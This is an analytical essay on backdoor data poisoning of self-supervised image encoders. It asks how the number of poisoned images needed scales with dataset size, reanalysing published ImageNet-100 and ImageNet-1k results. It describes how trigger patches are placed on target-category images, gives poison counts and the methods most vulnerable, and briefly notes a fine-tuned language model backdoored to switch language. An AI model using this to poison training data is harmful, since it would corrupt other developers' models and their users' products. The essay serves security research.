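# Do the poison rates found on ImageNet-100 carry over to self-supervised training on a billion images?

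## Poison rates, poison counts and the question of scale

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, which other software uses to classify, search or describe the picture. Developers can train an encoder on hand-labeled images, but labeling is expensive. In self-supervised learning, the images supply the training task without labels, so the training set can grow to the size of a web crawl. Developers trained one such encoder, SEER, on a billion random public Instagram images. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) write that nobody had inspected those images, which is surely right.

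An attacker can put altered images where a crawler will pick them up. Experiments show that such images can plant a hidden fault in an encoder, but many of these experiments used ImageNet-100, a set of about 127,000 images in 100 categories. They don't directly show how many altered images the same fault would take in a dataset thousands of times larger. The estimate depends heavily on whether one carries over the poison rate, meaning the share of images that are altered, or the poison count.

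### Training without labels

The usual recipe makes two views of each image by randomly cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colors. The encoder computes features for both views, and training adjusts the encoder to make the two sets of features more similar. Some methods, such as MoCo v2, also push them away from the features of other images, while BYOL works without this step. Training repeats the process for every image, usually over many passes through the dataset. Random crops of a dog have little in common except that they show parts of a dog, so the encoder does best by picking up on fur, ears and the like. Pictures of dogs therefore end up with similar features, although the training uses no labels.

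These features don't come with class labels. To build a classifier from them, developers commonly fit a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, run a small labeled set through it, and train a linear classifier on the resulting features. Saha and colleagues used 1 or 10 percent of ImageNet-100's labeled images for this. Encoders also serve as the visual component of large vision-language models, as *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes, so a fault in an encoder can affect products whose makers did not help train it.

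### What a backdoor is

A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces a result the attacker chose when the input contains a trigger, often a small square patch. *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defenses, separates two ways of getting a backdoor into a self-supervised encoder. In training manipulation, the attacker runs all of the training and hands over the finished model. In data poisoning, the attacker only adds poisoned examples to someone else's dataset. The number of poisoned examples matters only in this second case.

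In supervised training, an attacker can add the trigger to any picture and attach a false label. An unlabeled dataset has no labels to falsify, which affects the arithmetic of poison rates. Saha and colleagues therefore put the trigger only on images that show the target category, such as Rottweilers. They hypothesize that this works because a rigid patch looks nearly the same in both views of an image, which gives the network an easy way to match them. Since the patch appears only with Rottweilers, the network comes to associate it with them. Even when the developer then trains a linear probe on clean labeled images, the probe classifies a laptop with the patch on it as a Rottweiler.

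Researchers measure the damage as either an attack success rate or a count of false positives, and converting between the two is easy. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) reports the attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-bearing images from other categories that the classifier assigns to the target. Saha and colleagues count false positives. ImageNet-100's validation set has 5,000 images, 50 per category, so at most 4,950 can be false positives. Qian and colleagues report 2,593 false positives for an attack aimed at "laptop", which is a success rate of 52.4 percent.

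### One set of poisons, several percentages

In the standard ImageNet-100 experiment, the attacker alters about 650 images (the poison count, P) out of 127,000 (the dataset size, N), which is a poison rate of 0.5 percent. But ImageNet-100 has only about 1,300 images per category, so the same 650 images make up about half of the Rottweiler images (the share of the target category).

People confuse the poisoned share of the whole dataset with the poisoned share of the target category. A reader who sees "0.5 percent" is likely to picture trace contamination, and one who sees "half of the images" may picture a ruined dataset, though both describe the same dose. The higher dose in the literature, 1 percent, puts the trigger on every image in the target category, even though it sounds like a modest increase. An attacker who can only alter existing images in that category cannot exceed this dose.

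The poison rate equals the fraction of the target category that is poisoned times that category's share of the dataset. With 100 equal categories, each category's share is 1/100. STL-10, a smaller benchmark, has 10 categories, and ImageNet-1k has 1,000. The figures below for ImageNet-1k come from the set-up of Saha and colleagues, and the rest come from the set-ups of Qian and colleagues. Counts are rounded.

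| Dataset | Training images | Poison count | Poison rate | Share of target category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 50% |
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% |
| ImageNet-100 | 127,000 | 1,300 | 1% | 100% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% |

The STL-10 attack has ten times the poison rate of the 650-image attack on ImageNet-100. But the two attacks poison an equal share of the category, and the STL-10 attack uses the fewest poisoned images of the four.

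In a benchmark with equal categories, a percentage of a category converts to a percentage of the dataset by a fixed factor. Categories in web data are unequal in size, so the factor varies. A dataset of 100 million images in which one in 10,000 shows a Rottweiler would contain 10,000 Rottweiler images. Half of that category is 5,000 images, but half a percent of the dataset is 500,000, fifty times the number of Rottweiler images. Anyone who proposes to keep the percentage the same has to say which percentage, because the two readings here give counts that differ by a factor of 100.

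Papers seldom state the number of exposures, which is how many times the encoder processes a poison during training. It equals the poison count multiplied by the number of passes over the data. Qian and colleagues followed their ImageNet-100 encoders through 200 passes, so 650 poisons came to about 130,000 exposures. In the "laptop" run, the backdoor produced 416 false positives after 40 passes and 2,390 after 60, although the poison count and poison rate did not change. The encoder was also improving at everything else during those passes, so exposures are probably not the whole explanation. Exposures equal the poison count when a model sees each example only once, but they are hundreds of times the poison count when an encoder is trained for hundreds of passes.

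### The hypotheses as an exponent

Fix a level of success, say 80 percent, and let the required count P* be the smallest number of poisons that reaches it. The question of scale is how P* changes with N, and a convenient way to write the candidates down is

P* = c · N^a

where c depends on the attack and the training method, and a is the scaling exponent. If a = 1, the attacker needs a constant rate: ten times the data, ten times the poisons. If a = 0, a constant count will do, whatever the size of the dataset. In between, a = 0.5 means that ten times the data call for about three times the poisons. Over a factor of ten these differences look tolerable. If 650 were the required count at 127,000 images, then at a billion images a = 1 would give about 5 million poisons, a = 0.5 about 58,000, and a = 0 still 650.

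A constant poison rate was long the default, mostly by assumption. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that earlier work on poisoning the pretraining of language models assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, also used a constant rate for CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions. They calculated that, at the rates earlier supervised attacks had needed, an attacker would have to modify a million images, which they called unrealistic.

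There is a decent argument for the assumption. Training minimizes an average over all examples, so as clean data are added, a fixed set of poisons contributes less and less to that average, an effect known as dilution. The counterargument is that most clean images do not contain the trigger patch, so training on them may do nothing to undo what the network learned about it from the poisons. Much of the disagreement is over whether clean examples counteract the poisons, and theory alone has not settled it. In the statistical analysis of *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), a small poison rate produces a weak backdoor, while *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) offers a mechanism by which the required count need not grow with the dataset. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold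 and colleagues, 2025) proves that in some simple models a single poison is enough.

The exponent a may also be negative. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on data that included 500 poisons, which were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. Adding the patch to test images of other digits then made the classifier label 9.8 percent of them as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labeled images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent. They attribute the rise to contrast. If every 0 to 4 in the training data carries the patch, the network cannot learn whether the patch or the digit accounts for the label, and the clean images show that it is the patch. They held the poison count fixed and did not measure P*, and a supervised digit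 classifier is very different from a web-scale encoder. Still, over that range more clean data made the attack more effective, which corresponds to a negative a.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) also uses the letter a, but for a different exponent, which relates the poison rate to a language model's loss of quality on clean text.

### Why one dataset size is not enough

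Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on ImageNet-100 from 1 percent down to 0.05 percent and found that the backdoor had almost disappeared at the lowest rate. They list as a limitation that the attack does not succeed below 0.05 percent. In a dataset of 127,000 images, that rate is about 65 images, which is also about 5 percent of the target category. The threshold could therefore be stated as a share of the dataset, a number of images or a share of the target category, and these lead to very different predictions for a bigger dataset. Saha and colleagues seem to have partly noticed this, since they speculate elsewhere in the paper that a few hundred poisons might be enough in a much larger dataset.

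More runs at the same dataset size would not have shown how the attack scales. Suppose success depends on P/N^a, where P is the number of poisoned images, N is the dataset size and a is unknown. With N fixed, N^a is a constant, so changing a only relabels the horizontal axis of the graph, and every exponent fits the curve equally well. The first thing to check in a scaling experiment is therefore whether N varied.

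*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of attacks through captions, kept the poison rate fixed while the dataset grew, so the poison count grew too. If the number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the dataset (a = 1), the attack's success should have stayed level. Instead, it rose quickly and then flattened out. The rise suggests that a was below 1 over that range. The flat part doesn't help in choosing between exponents, because the attack was already working about as well as it could.

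### Why a dose that always works is not enough either

Flat parts like that one can mislead in other experiments too. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on datasets of between 50,000 and 3 million image-caption pairs. With 300 poisons, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size. That level line doesn't establish that a = 0, because with 75 poisons the backdoor held until the dataset reached a million pairs and weakened at two and three million.

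If the constant-rate hypothesis is right and the attack needs 0.005 percent of the data, then P* is 3 at 50,000 pairs, 50 at a million, 100 at two million and 150 at three million. A dose of 300 succeeds at every size, while a dose of 75 succeeds up to a million pairs and falls short at two and three million. This matches the published pattern, so the constant-rate hypothesis can produce the level line that appeared to refute it. An exponent of 0.5 can also reproduce the pattern. An exponent of zero (a = 0) fits badly, because the effect of 75 poisons should not have weakened if the required count were constant.

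Success at a saturated dose shows only that the threshold P* stayed below that dose, and P* may still have risen fiftyfold. Likewise, if a dose fails at every size, this shows only that P* stayed above it. Doses near the threshold are the informative ones, because a small shift in P* there visibly changes success.

### What a decisive test would vary

An experiment that varies both dataset size and poison count would answer the question. At each of several dataset sizes N, the researcher tests poison counts ranging from too low to succeed to high enough to succeed, and finds the count P* at which the attack reaches the chosen success level. The researcher then compares P* across dataset sizes. The slope of P* against N on logarithmic axes is the exponent.

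In a small-scale experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German at a trigger. They used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples and tried a range of poison counts at each size. In all three, the success rate passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisons. Even if the true crossing points were 50 at the smallest size and 90 at the largest, the exponent relating the required count to dataset size would be only about 0.13, which comes close to ruling out a constant rate for text fine-tuning of this kind. Comparisons across dataset sizes also need to hold the learning rate fixed, because at 1,000 examples changing it alone moved the required count from 20 to 90, a larger shift than the one from a hundred times more data.

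For self-supervised encoders, the result would also depend on what the added images show. If the number of poisoned images is fixed, adding new categories, as in the step from ImageNet-100 to ImageNet-1k, lowers the poison rate but leaves the poisoned share of the target category unchanged. Adding more images to every category lowers both. An attack that depends on the poisoned share of the target category would therefore appear to need a constant number of poisoned images in the first case and a constant poison rate in the second.

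The other choice is how long to train. Suppose an attack needs only a fixed number of exposures. If every run makes the same number of passes, a fixed poison count gives the same exposures at any dataset size, and the researcher will find a = 0. If every run has the same number of training steps, a dataset ten times as large gets a tenth of the passes, each poison appears a tenth as often, and the researcher will find a = 1. The attack is the same in both cases, so a test has to vary passes separately from N, or at least report them. Clarke and colleagues ran a control of this sort in one of their language-model experiments. They trained on the poisons alone for as many steps as on their largest mixture of poisoned and clean data, and the backdoor did not appear, so the extra steps could not explain the effect of the clean data.

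These experiments take a lot of compute, which probably partly explains why so few people have tried them. Carlini and Terzis put a single training run at roughly 100 GPU-hours for 3 million image-caption pairs and 600 for 15 million. A grid of five dataset sizes, six poison counts and three repeats would take ninety runs.

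## SSL-Backdoor on ImageNet-100: 650 poisoned images

The poison rate of 0.5 percent comes from Saha and colleagues, whose attack is known as SSL-Backdoor, after its code. Other researchers have since reused the rate, often with the same target categories and patches. With 0.5 percent of the images poisoned, the attack's success rate ranges from under 1 percent to 74 percent, depending on the training method and the target.

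### Set-up

The attacker in this study can only release altered images on the public web and does not need to know anything about the network or its settings. Besides planting the backdoor, the attacker wants the final classifier to stay accurate on images without the patch, because a drop in accuracy might make a developer suspicious.

For each experiment, Saha and colleagues picked one category of ImageNet-100 and pasted a patch at a random position on half of its images, which gave about 650 poisoned images. The patch was a four-by-four grid of random colors, enlarged and smoothed to 50 pixels square, and covered roughly 5 percent of the picture. They paired ten such patches with ten categories, among them Rottweiler, ambulance, gas mask and American lobster. They tested each pair with six self-supervised methods, training sixty poisoned encoders in total.

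Five of the six methods used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. MoCo v2 training made 200 passes over the data in batches of 256 images, with an average of 1.3 poisoned images per batch. One such run took about 12 hours on two graphics cards. Saha and colleagues explain that they used ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100 to keep the compute for a study of this size manageable, so the figure of 127,000 images has no other significance.

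They trained the linear probe on 1 percent of the labeled images, about 13 per category, leaving out any image they had poisoned. Random guessing would produce about 50 false positives out of a possible 4,950.

### Results for six training methods

Besides MoCo v2 and BYOL, Saha and colleagues tested a third view-matching method, MSF (mean shift), which also matches a view to the most similar images in a memory bank. The other three methods train the network on tasks other than matching views. In Jigsaw, the network works out the order of shuffled tiles, and in RotNet, it works out how far a picture has been turned. A masked autoencoder (MAE) fills in the three quarters of a picture that are hidden during training.

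The table gives averages over the ten targets, with about 650 poisoned images for each. The clean encoders were trained on unpoisoned data and tested on the same patched validation images.

| Training method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Attack success rate | Lowest and highest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29.1% | 289 and 3,682 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 16.8% | 14 and 2,520 |
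| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9.3% | 96 and 1,480 |
| MAE | 13 | 82 | 1.7% | 13 and 291 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1.3% | 13 and 154 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1.2% | 5 and 88 |

The clean figures are slightly unreliable. For BYOL, the ten individual results average 32, not the 15 that Saha and colleagues print in their summary row, but the difference is small next to 1,442. The poisoned encoders did as well as clean ones on ordinary images, with accuracy going from 49.9 to 50.1 percent for MoCo v2 and from 60.0 to 61.6 percent for BYOL. A developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the poisoning.

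Poisoning 0.5 percent of the data did plant a backdoor, in that MoCo v2's false positives rose twentyfold, but the probe still put more than 90 percent of the patched images in categories other than the target. None of the six methods reached an average success rate of 80 percent. If that is the standard, 650 poisoned images are too few for this attack even in a dataset of 127,000, and an estimate for a larger dataset can't assume that 650 was enough here.

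Results also varied widely around the averages from one target category to another. With BYOL, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of images when the target was "gas mask" and on 6 percent when it was "vacuum cleaner". The ranking of categories changed with the method. "Ambulance" was the second-weakest target for MoCo v2, with 103 false positives, and the strongest for MSF, with 2,520. "Tabby cat" was the strongest for MoCo v2 but produced only 35 false positives with MSF. Each category always came with the same patch, so the results can't separate the effect of the category from that of the patch.

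Some of this variation seems to be due to chance. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the same ten pairs, dose and training code. Two of the original authors took part. MoCo v2 averaged 703 false positives (14.2 percent) and BYOL 2,080 (42.0 percent), both nearly one and a half times the earlier averages. "Vacuum cleaner", BYOL's weakest target the first time, went from 289 false positives to 3,210 and became its second strongest. More accurate probes may account for part of BYOL's increase, but the MoCo v2 probes were no more accurate than before.

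This variation makes a scaling exponent hard to measure. If two training runs at the same dose and dataset size can differ by a factor of ten, then a comparison of two dataset sizes with one target each could mistake that variation for an effect of dataset size. Detecting a twofold or threefold change in the required number of poisoned images would take averages over many targets, and preferably repeated training runs.

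### More labels, more false positives

The result also depends on how the linear probe is trained. When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on 10 percent of the labels instead of 1 percent, keeping the encoders the same, false positives rose from 461 to 606 for MoCo v2, from 1,442 to 1,872 for BYOL and from 830 to 1,491 for MSF. For MSF with "goose" as the target, they rose from 607 to 3,379.

The contrast is larger in the 2021 version of the paper, where Saha and colleagues poisoned all 1,300 images of the category and tested MoCo v2 on five targets. A probe trained on 1 percent of the labels gave 1,058 false positives on average, and one trained on all the labels gave 2,383.

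A plausible reason is that a probe trained on few labels places its category boundaries poorly, so it may assign even features close to the Rottweilers to another category. More labels would improve the boundaries and make the attack more successful. Whatever the reason, the number of poisoned images needed depends on how many labels the developer gives the probe, as well as on the encoder. With "gas mask" as the target and the same 650 poisoned images, the attack on BYOL fell short of 80 percent success when the probe had 1 percent of the labels (3,682 false positives) and passed 80 percent when it had 10 percent (4,274).

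### Why some methods resisted

Saha and colleagues had predicted that Jigsaw and RotNet would resist the attack, because neither method matches two views of an image. The results agree with the prediction, but the poor quality of these encoders could also explain them. Their probes classified only about 20 percent of clean images correctly, against 50 to 60 percent for the view-matching methods. If an encoder has barely learned what a Rottweiler looks like, it has little to associate with the patch.

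Measurements by Tejankar and colleagues during a BYOL run give this some support. The Rottweiler attack produced only 73 false positives after 20 passes, when accuracy was 27 percent. It produced 392 after 40 passes and 3,145 after 60, when accuracy was 53 percent. So a view-matching encoder also resists the attack while it is weak. The experiment doesn't settle whether Jigsaw and RotNet are safe because of how they train or because they never became good enough for the attack to work.

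(The same run has something to say about exposures. Between pass 60 and pass 200, the encoder saw every poison another 140 times, and the false positives did not increase. They fluctuated between about 1,400 and 2,700 and ended at 1,927. Beyond some point, then, showing the same 650 images again added nothing.)

MAE learns good features, but its false positives rose only from 13 to 82. MAE did badly with a linear probe on so few labels, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the labeled images. Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken or remove a backdoor. MAE also used a different architecture, the ViT-B vision transformer. Any of these differences could explain the small increase.

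Tejankar and colleagues later trained the same kind of transformer on poisoned images with MoCo v3, which does match views. With a linear probe it gave 1,709 false positives, so the transformer itself offers no protection. Fine-tuning reduced the figure to 686, so it explains part of MAE's apparent robustness, but a fine-tuned MAE gave only 98 false positives on the four targets they tried. The remaining gap suggests that filling in hidden parts of a picture is less vulnerable to this attack than matching views. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because they fine-tuned MAE for 90 passes and MoCo v3 for 30, which gave MAE more time to lose the backdoor.

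So the constant c in P* = c · N^a varies a great deal between training methods, even when dataset size is fixed. A developer who trains a masked autoencoder on a billion images can't use results from BYOL to estimate how many poisoned images an attack needs.

### How the patch becomes a cue

Saha and colleagues changed their minds about why the attack works. In the 2021 version, they attributed it to random cropping. One view of a Rottweiler may contain the patch while the other crops it out. Training makes the features of the two views more similar, so the network learns to associate the patch with the dog.

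The published version tests the cropping explanation by modifying MoCo v2's training so that one view of each poisoned image always comes from the patched image and the other from the unpatched original. If the explanation were right, the attack should have worked very well, since no pair of views could have the patch in both. Instead, false positives fell from 461 to 52, not far above the 23 of a clean encoder.

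This makes sense in hindsight, because when only one of the two views has the patch, the easiest way to make their features agree is to ignore it. Saha and colleagues therefore replaced the cropping explanation with the co-occurrence account, in which the network learns the patch because both views show it and ties it to Rottweilers because it appears only on them.

The attack may have failed in the one-view experiment because the network never learned what the patch looks like, in which case the cropping explanation could still hold for a network that had. To test this, Saha and colleagues added patched images from random categories, another 0.5 percent of the dataset, and let the patch appear in both views of those images. The attack still failed, with 47 false positives. This control has a confound, though, because the patch no longer appeared only on Rottweilers, which by their own account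 should be enough to spoil the attack. The one-view result is good evidence against the cropping explanation, but the evidence for the replacement explanation is more indirect.

Some of that indirect evidence comes from an experiment without a target category. Saha and colleagues put a patch on 5 percent of the training images, about 6,500, chosen at random from all categories. The patch then lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by about 5 points on average across five patches, mostly because of one patch. In the standard attack, 650 poisons in one category lowered accuracy on patched images by about 4.5 points, so spreading the patch across categories took ten times as many poisons to cause a similar drop. With 1,300 poisons in one category, the drop was about 15 points.

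The untargeted experiment had the highest poison rate in the paper but one of the weaker effects, so the poison rate alone is not a reliable guide to an attack's strength. What the network learned also depended on which images carried the patch, while the poison rate measures only the percentage of the whole dataset that was poisoned.

If the co-occurrence account is right, the argument that clean images don't weaken a backdoor should hold for pictures of laptops. Clean pictures of Rottweilers, however, might weaken the association slightly, because they show the network Rottweilers without the patch. Adding a billion images of other things would then matter less than adding a million clean images of Rottweilers. This is an inference from the mechanism, and Saha and colleagues did not vary the clean data separately in their ImageNet-100 experiments.

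### From 1,300 poisons down to 65

SSL-Backdoor tested MoCo v2 at poison rates of 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 percent, or roughly 1,300, 650, 260, 130 and 65 images. The highest rate produced 1,683 false positives, a success rate of 34 percent. The count fell to 461 at 650 poisoned images and kept falling to almost zero at 65.

Doubling the poisons from 650 to 1,300, at the top of this range, multiplied the false positives by 3.7, a surprisingly steep rise. In the 2021 version, where the probe had all the labels, the same doubling took them from 571 to 2,383, a factor of 4.2. One possible reason is a threshold effect, with 650 poisons on the rising part of an S-shaped curve. But the doubling also removed the 650 Rottweilers without a patch that had remained in the training set. If those clean images had been weakening the attack, converting them into poisons would strengthen it both by adding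 poisons and by removing that interference.

The two explanations have different consequences for a larger dataset. If the attack only needs the poison count to reach a threshold, an attacker who can add 1,300 images gets the full effect whatever else the crawler collects. If the clean Rottweilers matter, the number of poisoned images needed also depends on how many ordinary Rottweiler photographs the crawler collects. The dose experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the poison count, the poisoned share of the target category and the number of exposures all fell by the same factor of twenty.

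The 2021 version of the paper gives the two doses as poison injection rates of "1.00" and "0.50", which are correct both as fractions of the category and as percentages of the dataset. The published version uses percentages of the dataset.

In a smaller experiment, Tejankar and colleagues trained BYOL on ImageNet-100 plus 700 patched pictures of a dish that isn't an ImageNet-100 category, such as chicken curry or deviled eggs. A probe then sorted pictures of 101 kinds of food. When the patch was added, it classified 3,127 of about 5,000 pictures as the target dish, a success rate of 63 percent. Their BYOL encoders had averaged 42 percent with 650 poisons and 650 clean images of the target category. The higher rate would be expected if clean images of the target weaken the attack, since the food experiment had practically none. Another possible explanation is that pictures of food are easier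 to confuse.

The other experiment suggests that the poisoned share of the target category doesn't by itself decide whether an attack works. It used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny pictures in ten equal categories, at a stated poison rate of 0.5 percent. That is 250 images, or 5 percent of the target category, airplanes. The patch still put 6,187 test pictures into the airplane category, against 741 for a clean encoder. On ImageNet-100, poisoning 5 percent of the target category had done next to nothing. If the stated rate is right, an attack can succeed with a small share of its target category, at least with BYOL and pictures only 32 pixels wide. But the CIFAR-10 attack also used about four times as many poisons as the failed one, at ten times the poison rate, so it doesn't show whether the number or the rate made the difference.

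Saha and colleagues guess that a few hundred poisons might be enough in a much larger dataset. They argue briefly that such a dataset would have more images per category, so even a low poison rate could mean a large number of poisons.

A low poison rate amounts to many poisons in a large dataset, but that helps the attacker only if success depends on the number of poisons rather than their share of the data. Even if the required number stayed constant as the dataset grew, a few hundred poisons would not work well, because on ImageNet-100, 650 gave MoCo v2 a success rate of 9 percent, and 260 did worse. A few hundred would work well in a larger dataset only if each poison became more effective as clean data were added.

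There is some support for this guess. A larger dataset usually produces a better encoder, and in the early passes of the BYOL run the backdoor grew stronger as the encoder improved. Clarke and colleagues also saw clean data strengthen a backdoor in their digit classifier. But the guess appears in both versions of the paper without an experiment to test it, and when Saha and colleagues moved to a larger dataset, ImageNet-1k, they used 1,300 poisons.

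## The same attack on ImageNet-1k: ten times as many images

ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet-1k. The full dataset adds about 1.2 million images, none of them from the Rottweiler category. Saha and colleagues attacked ImageNet-1k by putting the patch on all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler images, a poison rate of 0.1 percent. They reported that the attack succeeded but did not use it to study scale. The run is still close to a dilution test, because it used the same number of poisoned images as the 1,300-image attack on ImageNet-100 at a tenth of the poison rate.

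### 1,013 false positives

Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 on the poisoned dataset and fitted a linear probe with 1 percent of the labels, about 13 images per category as before. When they put the patch on the validation images, the probe classified 1,013 images from other categories as Rottweilers, compared with 52 for a clean encoder. On ordinary images, the two encoders were again about equally accurate (29.7 percent poisoned, 30.0 percent clean).

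The same target and patch produced 458 false positives on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisons, out of a possible 4,950. ImageNet-1k has 50,000 validation images, 50 per category, so 49,950 false positives are possible. The success rates and multiples below are calculated from the published counts.

| | ImageNet-100, 650 poisons | ImageNet-100, 1,300 poisons | ImageNet-1k, 1,300 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
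| Target | Rottweiler | average of ten | Rottweiler |
| Poison rate | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of target category | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| False positives, clean encoder | 25 | 23 | 52 |
| False positives, poisoned encoder | 458 | 1,683 | 1,013 |
| Attack success rate | 9.3% | 34% | 2.0% |
| Multiple of the clean figure | 18 | 74 | 19 |

Dilution nearly eliminated the attack as measured by success rate. For Rottweilers, the rate fell from 9.3 percent on ImageNet-100 to 2.0 percent on ImageNet-1k, even though the attacker had twice as many poisons. At an equal poison count, it fell from 34 to 2.0 percent. But measured as a multiple of the clean figure, the Rottweiler attack did as well on ImageNet-1k as on ImageNet-100.

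### Why the two measures disagree

Random guessing gives about 50 false positives on either dataset, which is 1 percent of the possible total with 100 categories and 0.1 percent with 1,000. So an attack that raises false positives to 20 times the chance level has a success rate of 20 percent on ImageNet-100 and 2 percent on ImageNet-1k.

The clean encoders' false positives fell from 0.5 percent of the possible total on ImageNet-100 to 0.1 percent on ImageNet-1k, a factor of 4.9. The success rate of the Rottweiler attack fell by a factor of 4.6, so the lower baseline is enough to account for the whole drop.

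The fairer measure depends on what the patch does to a picture's features. If it overrides the rest of the picture in some fraction of cases, the number of other categories doesn't matter and the success rate is the right measure. The multiple would then overstate the attack's strength on ImageNet-1k, where a perfect attack would score 961, compared with 198 on ImageNet-100. But the patch may only raise the Rottweiler score, which must still exceed the scores of all the other categories. The same increase is enough less often with 999 other categories than with 99, so the multiple would be fairer. The low success rates show that the patch isn't overriding most pictures, so this second account is probably closer to the truth here. The first would be closer for an attack that succeeds nearly every time.

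Differences in chance level also distort comparisons with smaller benchmarks. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) reports a success rate of about 13 percent for SSL-Backdoor against MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10, with 1 percent of the images poisoned. Random guessing among ten categories would give about 10 percent. The attack therefore reached 1.3 times the chance level on CIFAR-10, 9 times on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisons and 20 times on ImageNet-1k, even though its success rate fell from 13 to 9.3 to 2.0 percent across the three.

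Supervised training shows a similar drop between benchmarks. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025), SSL-Backdoor's poisons had a success rate against supervised classifiers of 80.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 24.8 percent on ImageNet-100. These classifiers learn from labels throughout, so the drop can't be due to a probe with too few labels. But the datasets also differ in image size and much else, so the number of categories may explain only part of the drop.

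The multiple has its own weakness because it divides by a small, erratic number. For MoCo v2 with 650 poisons on ImageNet-100, the multiple ranges from 3 for "vacuum cleaner" to 370 for "tabby cat", so the agreement between 18 and 19 could easily be luck.

The results that agree also came from different doses, since the ImageNet-1k run used twice as many poisons. ImageNet-100 has no separate Rottweiler figure at 1,300 poisons, but the average over ten targets is a reasonable substitute, because Rottweiler was close to average at 650 poisons (458 false positives against an average of 461). With that substitute, the multiple falls from 74 on ImageNet-100 to 19 on ImageNet-1k. (The ten clean results average 30, not the printed 23, which would lower the 74 to 57.) At an equal poison count, both measures show the attack weakening on the larger dataset, by a factor of 17 on one and 3 or 4 on the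 other.

### Which exponents fit

The two measures also give different scaling exponents. The attack reached 18 or 19 times the clean figure with 650 poisons on ImageNet-100 and 1,300 on ImageNet-1k. By that measure, the required number of poisons doubled while the dataset grew tenfold, which gives an exponent of about 0.3.

If the attack must reach a success rate of 2.0 percent, it needs 1,300 poisons on ImageNet-1k. On ImageNet-100, that rate is about 100 false positives. MoCo v2 passed that level somewhere between 65 poisons, which had almost no effect, and 650, which gave 461 false positives on average. If it took 650 poisons to reach that level, the exponent is again 0.3. If it took 130, the exponent is 1 and the attack needs a constant poison rate. If it took close to 65, the exponent is about 1.3. These results are therefore compatible with a constant poison rate, but also with a required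 number of poisons that grows much more slowly than the dataset.

Both calculations give a nonzero exponent, but both rest on the assumption that only the dataset size changed in the ImageNet-1k experiment. Several other things changed too, and most of them would lower the number of Rottweiler false positives.

### What else changed

One of them is that ImageNet-1k has more than a hundred dog breeds, so a picture that the encoder places among the dogs can be classified as many breeds other than "Rottweiler". Saha and colleagues list the five categories with the most false positives as Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, EntleBucher and Rottweiler. If the list runs from most to fewest, each of the other four breeds had at least 1,013 false positives, and the five together had more than 5,000 patched images, about 10 percent of the validation set. Most of those would be failures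 for an attacker who needs "Rottweiler" but successes for one who needs only a dog. Saha and colleagues don't give clean figures for the other four breeds, so the size of the increase is unknown.

The loss of accuracy on patched images is a check that doesn't depend on which classes the misclassified images are assigned to. On ImageNet-1k, the clean encoder's probe classified 25.1 percent of patched images correctly and the poisoned encoder's probe 19.5 percent, so the backdoor reduced correct answers by about 22 percent. For Rottweiler on ImageNet-100 with 650 poisons, accuracy fell from 46.4 to 35.1 percent, a relative loss of 24 percent. For the ten-target average with 1,300 poisons, it fell from 47.0 to 31.8 percent, a relative loss of 32 percent.

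At an equal poison count, this measure falls only from 32 to 22 percent, a much smaller drop than the seventeenfold one in success rate. This suggests that the patch still disturbed the features considerably on ImageNet-1k but sent fewer pictures to the target category. The comparison isn't neutral, however, because the ImageNet-1k probe was more easily disrupted. Even with a clean encoder, it lost 16 percent of its correct answers when the patch was added, compared with 7 percent on ImageNet-100.

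The probe was also less accurate on ordinary images, at 30 percent on ImageNet-1k against 50 percent on ImageNet-100. It had the same number of labels per category but ten times as many categories to separate. In the Rottweiler experiment on ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues kept the same encoder but trained the probe on 10 percent of the labels instead of 1 percent, and false positives rose from 458 to 1,310, a factor of 2.9. If the weaker probe on ImageNet-1k reduced the attack's success by a similar factor, it would explain a large part of the drop from 9.3 to 2.0 percent.

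Saha and colleagues don't say whether the ImageNet-1k run made 200 passes over the data, like the ImageNet-100 runs. If it did, the encoder processed the 1,300 poisons about 260,000 times in total, the same as on ImageNet-100 with that many poisons. If they cut training to the same number of steps as on ImageNet-100, the run made only 20 passes and the total was about 26,000, which could explain part of the drop.

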